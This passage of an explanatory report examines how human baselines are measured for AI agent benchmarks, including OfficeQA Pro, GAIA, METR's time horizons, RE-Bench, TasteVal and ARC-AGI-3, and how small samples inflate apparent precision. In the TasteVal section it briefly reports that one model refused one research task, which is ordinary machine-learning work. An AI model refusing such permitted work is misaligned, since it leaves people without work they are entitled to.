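*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) tests search through one large archive instead of the open web. The archive contains nearly a century of US Treasury Bulletins, with 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. A typical question requires finding figures in several tables and calculating a result from them. Many of the older issues are scans, and later issues often revise earlier figures.

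Three annotators answered 30 randomly chosen questions. They had helped write the benchmark and knew the documents, but they didn't answer questions they had written or reviewed. In one setting, they searched the whole archive through a website with basic keyword search. In the other, they received the exact pages they needed. The researchers timed the annotators and gave them the same instructions as the agents.

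The agents' results are averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents worked either from the original PDF files or from structured text that software had converted from them.

| | People | Agents with PDFs | Agents with converted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, pages supplied | 51.1% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Correct, whole archive | 34.6% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Minutes, pages supplied | 19.2 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
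| Minutes, whole archive | 31.4 | 15.4 | 3.5 |

People got almost half of the questions wrong even when given the right pages, so searching can't have been their main problem. If a correct answer requires finding the right pages and then using them correctly, dividing the whole-archive score by the score with pages supplied gives a rough estimate of how often the search succeeded. This estimate is 68% for people and 70% for agents working from the same PDFs, so the two were about equally good at finding the right pages, and the agents' advantage came from reading and calculating. With converted text, the agents' estimate rises to 79%.

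The estimate for people may be slightly too low. They first attempted the questions with the whole archive, so that they wouldn't have seen the right pages in advance, and then again with those pages supplied. Any benefit from the first attempt would raise the second score and make searching look harder than it was.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues report that people always answered the OfficeQA Pro questions. One likely reason is that the bulletins contain so many similar figures that there is nearly always a plausible one to submit. The annotators' most common error was to pick a figure that differed subtly from the right one, such as total "Public Debt Securities" instead of total interest-bearing public debt. Similarly, the agents often settled on the first plausible value, although they were instructed to look for the latest revision.

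Other human errors were simpler. One person answered in trillions instead of millions, and another typed 0.8525 instead of 0.88525. The scores in the table allow no numerical error. With a 5% tolerance, the typo would have counted as correct, since it is off by only 3.7%. The answer in the wrong unit would still have failed, although a colleague would probably have understood it.

The averages also hide a large difference between the annotators. If all three had results for 30 questions, the average could not be 34.6%, because 31 correct answers out of 90 is 34.4% and 32 is 35.6%. Some published individual results are fractions of 29, which suggests that one annotator's result for one question is missing. That annotator must then have answered only three or four questions correctly (10% to 14%), while the other two averaged 45% to 47%. Those two scored within about five points of the agents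 with PDFs, so most of the 15-point gap between people and agents comes from one person.

The 30 questions come from OfficeQA Full, which adds 113 easier questions to the 133 in OfficeQA Pro, so the human scores are not comparable with the best agent's 48.1% on OfficeQA Pro. The easier questions are those that two earlier agents both answered correctly, so OfficeQA Pro leaves out questions that suited agents. A human test on OfficeQA Pro alone would probably have been more favorable to people.

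In *AGORA*, the graduate researchers did better than agents at searching documents, scoring 82.5% on 40 questions where the best model scored 60.0%. The researchers used the same text search tool as the agents, while the OfficeQA annotators had to search thousands of scanned pages with only a website's basic search. The questions and the people were different too, so we can't tell how much the search tool mattered, but the two studies together show that neither result represents a general human level for work with documents.

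### GAIA and questions chosen to be easy for people

People scored 92% on Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues' *GAIA* (2023), mainly because of how the team designed and selected the questions. The team wanted the 466 questions, written for general AI assistants, to be conceptually simple for people, if sometimes tedious. One asks for the number of participants in a particular clinical trial, as listed on a US government website. People typically needed about 6 minutes for the simplest questions and 17 for the most complex, so GAIA requires much less persistence than BrowseComp.

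Two new annotators independently answered each question. If both matched the writer's answer, the question stayed unchanged. Otherwise the team corrected or removed it. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also tends to remove questions that people often get wrong. The 92% comes from this process, not from a separate test of new people on the finished benchmark.

Only 68% of the draft questions passed without changes. If two annotators had each independently answered 92% of the drafts correctly, both would have been right about 85% of the time. The gap between 68% and 85% suggests that the 92% score excludes many of the failures that Mialon and colleagues attributed to the questions. Excluding those failures is reasonable for estimating how often people make mistakes on clear questions, but it makes the human score higher than it would have been on the drafts.

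GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% on GAIA in 2023. The best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 64.8% on the 165 public questions. An agent that scored above the annotators' 92% would make fewer careless mistakes than they did on questions that people find easy. It could still do worse than people on harder questions, which GAIA excludes by design.

Researchers can also select questions based on how models perform. Besides its hand-written questions, *K-BrowseComp* includes 100 written by an AI agent, keeping only those that two smaller models both failed. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 26% on these. People might do much better, but part of their lead would come from the selection, just as the selection in GAIA helps explain why people score 92%.

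## Professionals on software and AI research tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests skilled professionals mainly to find out how long tasks take them. It uses those times to measure the tasks' difficulty, then works out what length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the method in March 2025, draws on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

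### How METR times people

Most of METR's longer tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. In one that takes about an hour, the baseliner must infer conversion rules from examples and write a script that converts data from one format to another. Each task has a target score, and a program checks whether the result reaches it.

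The baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. Because the baseliners earned bonuses for success and speed, those who doubted they would finish a task could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving on to one that suited them better.

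METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which for $n$ times is the $n$th root of their product. This suits tasks where taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long. For 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, METR's researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

A logistic curve then relates a task's length $t$ to a model's chance of success:

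$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. At $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. Models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks a sixth to a quarter as long as their horizon, so a model with a two-hour horizon would reach 80% on tasks of about 25 minutes.

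### Leaving out the failures

Suppose two people complete a task in one hour and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR uses only successful attempts (286 of about 460) to estimate task length, so it ignores the third person and takes the geometric mean of the other two times, $\sqrt{1 \cdot 4} = 2$ hours. Counting the failure as an eight-hour time gives $\sqrt[3]{1 \cdot 4 \cdot 8} \approx 3.2$ hours, which is still too short because the third person would have needed more than eight hours.

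But if the third person had quit after half an hour, counting that as a completed time would lower the length to about 1.3 hours. Failures therefore need different treatment from successes, because a failed half-hour attempt shows only that the person would have needed more than half an hour.

METR gives two reasons for leaving failures out. It would need many more attempts to work out how the chance of success grows with time on each task, and many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise. The second reason is only partly convincing, because models also give up. METR examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that in half of them the model had abandoned the task prematurely or submitted a solution without checking it, which is close to what the pay scheme encouraged people to do.

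METR acknowledges that its method underestimates task lengths and therefore what models can do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that correcting for this by taking failed attempts into account raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

The same analysis found that an error in task times as large as the typical difference between baseliners would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A two-hour horizon could then be anything from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. The estimated doubling time is much more certain, and changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task takes people 40% longer than METR's figure, every model's horizon rises by 40% and the doubling time stays the same.

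Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem for the trend. On many of the longest tasks, fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded, so leaving out failures probably lowers the time estimates for those tasks the most. METR may also have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, which would lower the estimates for long tasks further, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Both errors would make progress look slower than it is.

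METR also applied its time-horizon method to the baseliners, who succeeded half of the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3 had a longer horizon of about 110 minutes. METR considers the human figure artificially low because of the pay scheme and warns against comparing it directly with the models' horizons.

An online post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how much such comparisons depend on the human baseliners' motivation. The post estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to theirs. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate is 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, but it would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The model and human success curves run close together, so a modest change in the human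 success rate greatly shifts the point where they cross.

### Knowing the code

METR's baseliners were skilled but new to the material. To see how much that mattered, METR took five real issues from one of its own software projects and compared contracted baseliners with the project's maintainers, who knew the code. METR has times from both groups for four pieces of work.

| Work | Maintainer | Baseliner | Ratio | Extra time |
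|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Correct the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 93 min |
| Fix one part of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

METR reports that the baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The extra time, shown in the last column, was between 64 and 93 minutes in every case, although one job took the maintainers four times as long as the others. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the project than a general lack of speed. If that time is about 80 minutes, a job that takes a maintainer four hours would take a newcomer only a third longer. But there are only four cases, and a longer job might involve more unfamiliar code. The person who worked on the statistical procedure also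 hadn't quite finished after 113 minutes, since the maintainers asked for minor changes before accepting the work.

A second small test had a similar result. SWE-bench Verified is a set of bug fixes from public software projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. METR's baseliners attempted four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two fixes estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, within the estimated range.

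The comparison doesn't fully separate skill from familiarity, because the maintainers had more of both. Some baseliners didn't know the project's tools, and one question was "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data and the steps that process it). But the baseliners were experienced professionals and still needed more than an hour for five-minute jobs, so general skill is a poor substitute for knowing the code.

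The models, by contrast, knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project. None of about 30 model runs fully succeeded in adding comments to the ten files, which was the simplest job for the maintainers. Overall, the models' success rates fit the baseliners' times much better than the maintainers'. A one-hour horizon on METR's scale therefore means an hour of work for a capable newcomer, which someone who knows the code might do in five minutes.

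HCAST tasks need less background knowledge than the work in METR's own project, so the effect should be smaller there, but it is still present. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit their answer.

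This may help to explain a result in Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models. Human time predicted a task's difficulty for models well, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. If people spend most of a ten-minute attempt reading instructions, the time is a poor measure of the work itself. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

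### RE-Bench and the time allowed

Some research tasks have no natural finishing point, so researchers fix the time allowed and compare the results. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with seven machine learning research tasks. One task is to make a model's training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Sixty-one experts (here, people with professional skill in the field) made 71 eight-hour attempts to improve on a starting solution. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the result matches a strong reference solution.

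The results varied widely. Experts matched or beat the reference solution in 24% of attempts and scored zero after a full working day in 18%.

Whether experts or agents scored higher depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Judging by METR's recordings, people probably spend much of the first two hours reading and setting up, whereas an agent can submit something useful within minutes.

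The 32-hour result is the best of four eight-hour attempts by experts. One person working for 32 hours might have done better, by building on earlier work, or worse, by staying with a poor idea.

METR's time horizon also includes the RE-Bench tasks, but it treats them differently from HCAST tasks. It counts each as an eight-hour task, and a model succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Many of the experts must have scored below that average. o3 reached it in 40% of its runs. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

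### Longer tasks and newer models

As models improved, METR needed more long tasks. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Timing people on such tasks is expensive. For 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, two attempts per task would require 3,200 hours of professional work. At 144 dollars an hour, roughly the rate that METR's 2025 paper used for a software engineer, that would cost about 460,000 dollars, and some of the attempts would fail.

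Partly for this reason, the human times are weakest for long tasks, which now matter most. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that these tasks more often have guessed times than measured ones. Cotra works at METR, which estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's latest update, from November, adds new and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. The experts' lead at eight hours in RE-Bench was therefore a lead over the agents of 2024, and the results of the people METR tested are no longer an upper reference for such tasks.

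People still did better on some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result may partly reflect the choice of judges, since METR's staff design such tests for a living and know what they need.

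### Designing experiments in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower research skill, choosing good experiments and learning from the results. In each of eight tasks, a person or model tries to get the best score on a machine learning problem, for example by selecting the text on which to train a small language model. The person or model describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent runs it and reports back. Everyone uses the same agent, so slow programming doesn't count against anyone. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

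Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their task, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field, which should have reduced the disadvantage of being new to the problem. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

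At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is how much computing the model and the best expert each need to reach the same score. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours of computing and the model reaches it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which doesn't mean that its final results were 2.3 times as good.

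This baseline combines the best expert result on each task, so it is harder to match than any one expert's results. With 24 experts and eight tasks, there were three experts per task on average. A fourth expert of equal ability would have had a one-in-four chance of beating the other three, so someone who attempted all eight tasks could expect to set the best result on only two. The model's figure is an average over six runs per task rather than its best run. Both choices favor people, so Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert is probably larger than 2.3 times.

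The reference is also imprecise. If experts' results on a task follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the typical expert, the best of three 0.85 and the best of four 1.03. One outstanding researcher could raise the reference for a task much further. The published interval can't reflect this possibility because it comes from resampling the tasks and recorded attempts, which can't produce an attempt better than the best one recorded.

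The choice of tasks matters even more. Efficiency relative to the experts often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more, so a different set of eight could give quite a different average. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but when Jaffe and Sherburn compared it with the experts on the other seven, the result was almost the same, at 2.25. The lower end of the interval, 1.15, is slightly above equality, so the model is probably ahead of these experts on such tasks, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

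The model's cost advantage is much clearer. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. Most of the expert cost is salary at $119 an hour, which suggests about 75 hours of paid work per attempt. These experts had much more time than METR's baseliners on most tasks, so impatience is less likely to explain their results.

The strongest experts were still better than the models at telling real improvements from random variation. They began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The experts also monitored the coding agent more closely, asking a program that reported on its progress a median of 28 questions per attempt. The models asked questions in only 69% of their runs, with a median of four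 in those runs.

The experts and the models could both see a reliable score after each experiment, which researchers often lack. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models without that score. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had the score, and their efficiency might also have fallen without it.

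## Members of the public in ARC-AGI-3

METR and TasteVal recruited professionals. For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, ARC Prize Foundation invited members of the public, because the benchmark is meant to test how well someone learns something entirely new. The human results also define the scoring, with full marks for an agent that completes every game in about as few actions as a typical person who completed it.

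ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize, players of the game vc33, for example, have to discover that they should shift volume between objects until the objects reach certain heights. The 25 public games have six to ten levels each. The first level is easy, and later ones combine rules the player has already worked out. The other 110 games are private and harder.

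### What "100% solvable" means

The ARC Prize Foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games. The 90-minute sessions took place in San Francisco. Participants earned a fixed fee plus 5 dollars for each game they finished. They could try each game only once but could restart the current level. After 20 minutes on one game, they saw a prompt to wrap up, and after 30 minutes they had to stop.

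This is a large study for a game benchmark. *VISTA* (2026), a study of agents in visual games, lists 106 online participants for one similar benchmark and two graduate students for another. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says the study is probably the largest of its kind for an AI benchmark, although an online study of the earlier ARC puzzles had more than three times as many participants. ARC Prize also gives the number of people as 458 instead of 486, without explaining the difference.

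The best-known result, that humans can solve 100% of the games, follows from the rule that a game qualified only if at least two of about ten people finished it. Developers reworked candidate games that didn't meet this rule. The 100% is therefore not any one person's score, and nobody tried all 135 games, since participants got through only about nine per session.

ARC Prize Foundation doesn't give an average completion rate, but its published results for the public games are enough to calculate one.

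| Public game | People who played | People who finished |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 |
| su15 | 13 | 3 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| **All 25 games** | **342** | **145 (42%)** |

People finished 42% of the games they played. One game, lp85, had 54 players, far more than any other, but weighting every game equally raises the average only to 45%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The rate for the private games is probably lower, since ARC Prize Foundation describes them as significantly more difficult for people too.

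Many people who failed to finish a game still completed most of its levels. For example, only 2 of 14 people finished all nine levels of bp35, but at least eight others completed six or more.

Some very hard games could also have qualified by luck. If each person has a chance $p$ of finishing a game, the chance that at least two of ten do so is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10} - 10p(1-p)^9$$

A game that only one person in ten can finish has a 26% chance of qualifying. If it does, its completion rate in the test will be at least 20%, and 23% on average, which is more than twice the true rate. The published 42% may be slightly too high, because the same attempts probably helped decide which games to keep. Testing the finished games on a new group of people would give a fairer estimate.

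### Crowd workers on the earlier puzzles

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reported average and best-case human results separately for ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 aren't interactive. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The team tested 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers on 400 training puzzles and 400 harder evaluation puzzles. Most workers got five random puzzles, with three tries at each. Each worker earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately. On average, more than ten people attempted each puzzle.

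| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| If dropouts had failed all their remaining puzzles | 73.3% | 55.9% |
| If dropouts had solved all their remaining puzzles | 77.2% | 68.9% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The middle rows deal with the workers who left early, including 242 of the 946 people assigned to the evaluation puzzles. As a result, 13.3% of the expected evaluation data is missing. If all the missing attempts had failed, the success rate would be about $0.867 \times 64.2 = 55.7\%$, close to the reported lower bound. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic. People who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to leave, so the true average may be a little below 64.2%.

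The 64.2% and 98.8% figures summarize the same attempts. The first is an average, and the second is the share of puzzles that at least one person solved. ARC-AGI-3's 42% is also an average, while its "100%" is the share solved by at least two people. LeGris and colleagues describe the average as what a paid Mechanical Turk worker typically does at the given pay rate. They treat the share of puzzles that anyone solved as better evidence of what people are capable of.

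The workers also differed a lot. On the evaluation puzzles, 33.8% solved everything they tried and 16.7% solved nothing. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance on each of five random puzzles, about 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. Dropouts who tried only one or two puzzles explain some of the difference, but they can't explain all of it. About 9% of the wrong answers were copies of a grid already on the screen, which could mean that workers made little effort or had no idea what the rule was.

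More motivated or more capable people can do much better than the crowd workers. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tested the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The crowd workers tried different, public puzzles, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a model that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-1 could be described as well above or well below human level, depending on which group it is compared with.

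### How the score uses human results

In ARC-AGI-3, the score for a level depends on the number of actions $a$ that the agent needs and a human reference $h$:

$$s = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Only actions in the game count, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves. The reference is the upper median number of actions among the people who completed the level, which is the middle count, or the higher of the two middle counts if there are two.

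If four people complete a level in 20, 25, 40 and 60 actions, the reference is 40, the third-best result. An agent that takes 50 actions scores $(40/50)^2 = 64\%$. It would score 16% if the reference were the best result, 20.

The Decoder reported that the reference at launch was the second-best of the ten players. The same agent would have scored $(25/50)^2 = 25\%$ under that rule. Within a month, ARC Prize switched to the median and raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%. One reason was that finding the shortest solution could depend on luck, since in at least one game an early choice could rule it out before the player had any way to know.

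ARC Prize estimated the combined effect of the changes at about half a percentage point. That is plausible for the agents of the time, which completed few levels, but the effect could be much larger for an agent that completes most levels.

The formula above applies the limit of 1.15 after squaring, because the text of ARC Prize Foundation's paper and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, which describes the current rule, both give a maximum level score of 115%. The formula printed in the paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%.

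The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so finishing four of five levels earns at most 10/15, or 67%.

The limit matters because high scores on some levels can offset low scores on others. In a six-level game, an agent that scores 115% on the first five levels can take 26% more actions than the reference on the last level and still get 100% for the game. With the printed formula, it could take more than twice as many actions as the reference. An agent can therefore get a total score of 100% without matching the human reference on every level, although ARC Prize describes the score that way.

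The reference is also more demanding than a median of all players would be, because it leaves out everyone who didn't complete the level. For a hard level, it therefore describes the better players and may rest on very few of them. Only two of 14 people completed the last level of bp35, and the reference is the slower of their two results. The last level also counts the most.

An online commenter, momom2, estimated from the published graphs that an average participant would score 40% to 80%. The level counts for the public games imply an average of at most about 64%, even if everyone had played efficiently and everyone outside the published top ten for each game had done as well as the list allows. The real average must be lower, since slow players lose credit on the levels they complete. It is probably lower still on the harder private games.

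### Skipped games and excluded people

Some participants moved quickly from game to game, dropping hard ones and trying more easy ones. ARC Prize Foundation excluded their sessions and attributes the behavior to a misunderstanding of the incentives, but skipping hard games was a sensible way to earn more. Someone with a 10% chance of finishing the current game in the next ten minutes can expect to earn $0.50 by continuing, or $2.50 by switching to a game they have a 50% chance of finishing in that time. METR's bonuses gave its baseliners a similar reason to give up on hard tasks, while WebShop's flat pay rewarded any quick purchase.

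Excluding these people raises the completion rate. If four of ten players finish a game and two of the other six make little effort, removing those two raises the rate from 40% to 50%. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people can do when they try. ARC Prize Foundation describes the group only as a small subset, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Excluding participants could raise or lower the human reference. On hard levels it may have no effect, because people who skip a level have no action count for it. On easier levels, excluding one person can change the reference a lot. If the person who took 60 actions in the earlier example were excluded, the reference would fall from 40 to 25 and the agent's score from 64% to 25%. Excluding the person who took 20 would leave both unchanged.

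A second filter may have removed more plays than the exclusions did. A play counted as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions and lasted less than 30 minutes. If 486 people played about nine games each, they would have produced roughly 4,400 plays, but the study has 2,893 attempts. The average of nine may be imprecise, and the excluded sessions explain part of the gap, but many of the missing plays could be games that people quit almost immediately. If all the missing plays were unfinished, a completion rate of 42% would fall to 28%.

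Failed attempts were also shorter than successful ones, with medians of 5.9 and 8.1 minutes. At least half of the failures therefore came long before the 20-minute prompt, so the per-game time limit can't have caused them. The session limit may have contributed, since nine games in 90 minutes leaves ten minutes for each. Some people were probably stuck, but others might have finished with more patience or a reason to stay.

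### Agents from March to November

At release, the best model on the official leaderboard was Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.5%. The leaderboard uses 55 of the private games and stops an agent that takes five times as many actions as the human reference on a level. This limit has little effect on scores, because an agent that slow would earn at most 4% for the level.

Part of the early gap between people and models came from the format. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games to text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of these versions, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. The preview version of the same model had scored 0.4% on the official leaderboard. The text versions are not exact copies, since some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. The public games are also easier than the private ones.

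The software around a model, known as its harness, also made a large difference on one game. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87, which half of the human players finished. On bp35, which only 2 of 14 people finished, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the model developer's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

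| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | |

The adapted setup dates from July, when OpenAI objected to the official result for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of cd82 when it could keep its reasoning, whereas no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. According to The Decoder, the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action.

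The GPT-6 Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, well above its best score in the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. The correct comparison uses Astra's standard score of 62.7%.

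Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November only with the adapted setup. Zvi Mowshowitz gives its standard score in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and Claude Fable 5.2's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The standard setup is better for comparing models with one another, since all of them work under the same conditions. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players could remember their earlier reasoning, while a model in the standard setup loses its reasoning after every move. A third setup, in which Astra could also write and run code, favors the model too much. ARC Prize notes that participants had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

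In the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize calls this reference "the median tested human", but it includes only people who completed the level, so the comparison understates the model's lead over a typical participant. Even the model's standard score of 62.7% is probably higher than an average participant's would be, since that participant would score at most about 64% on the easier public games.

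The score doesn't show whether Astra also beats the best person, because it is capped at 100%. ARC Prize Foundation does record the fewest actions anyone needed on each level the first time they saw it. This composite of the best results would be a harder test for agents than the median.

People were still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Participants cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. At a 42% completion rate, that comes to about $35 per finished game, although the completion rate comes from the easier public games.

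Much smaller systems also did well in the annual ARC Prize competition, where entries run without internet access on limited hardware. The winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an openly available model, one graphics processor and nine hours of runtime. Its developers built it for these games and gave it files for recording confirmed rules and rejected guesses. The human participants had no such preparation, and the competition scores partly reflect what the developers already knew about the games.

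## Uncertainty, consistency and reporting when few people are tested

ARC-AGI-3's human results come from several hundred people, but many agent benchmarks test only a handful. WebShop's "average human" score comes from eight workers, WebArena's original baseline from five students, and OfficeQA Pro's from three annotators. Such studies can still contain hundreds of episodes, which makes their scores look more precise than they are.

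### Many episodes from few people

WebShop's workers succeeded in 50% of their episodes, and the test set has 500 tasks. If 500 episodes were independent, like coin tosses, the standard error of the success rate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. But one worker's episodes resemble each other. Someone who buys the first product in one episode will probably do it again in the next, so the second episode adds little information about workers in general.

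The workers' own success rates are a better guide to the uncertainty. They ranged from 10% to 69.5%, a spread of 59.5 points. In samples of eight from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest values are 2.85 standard deviations apart on average, which suggests a standard deviation between workers of about 21 points. The standard error of the average is then $21/\sqrt{8}$, or about 7.4 points, the same as about 46 independent episodes would give. A 95% interval for the average success rate of workers like these runs from about 33% to 67%, compared with 46% to 54% if all 500 episodes were independent.

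This calculation assumes that the workers did equal numbers of episodes, that their success rates are roughly normally distributed, and that the eight are a random sample of the workers being described. The assumption of normality matters least, because if eight workers with equal numbers of episodes average 50% and range from 10% to 69.5%, their standard deviation must be between 17 and 28 points whatever the distribution, and the standard error between 6 and 10. The assumption of random sampling is more doubtful, since all eight had passed a qualification test and five belonged to the expert pool. The standard error of 7.4 points therefore applies to workers recruited and coached in the same way, not to crowd workers in general.

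More episodes from the same people would hardly help. If $k$ people each do $m$ episodes, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m}{k}}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of people's true success rates and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single episodes around a person's own rate. For WebShop, $\tau$ is about 20 points (slightly less than 21, because luck explains part of the observed spread) and $\sigma$ about 46.

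| People | Episodes each | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 62 | 500 | 7.4 points |
| 8 | 625 | 5,000 | 7.1 points |
| 32 | about 16 | 500 | 4.1 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |

Collecting ten times as many episodes from the same eight workers would reduce the standard error by only 0.3 points, while spreading the original 500 episodes over 32 workers would nearly halve it. Warrier and colleagues chose the more efficient design for their grid worlds, with 517 participants solving five problems each. The small standard error is appropriate only for estimating how these eight workers perform on tasks of this kind.

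Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for data that come in groups, or clusters. With many scores, it is practically the same as

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

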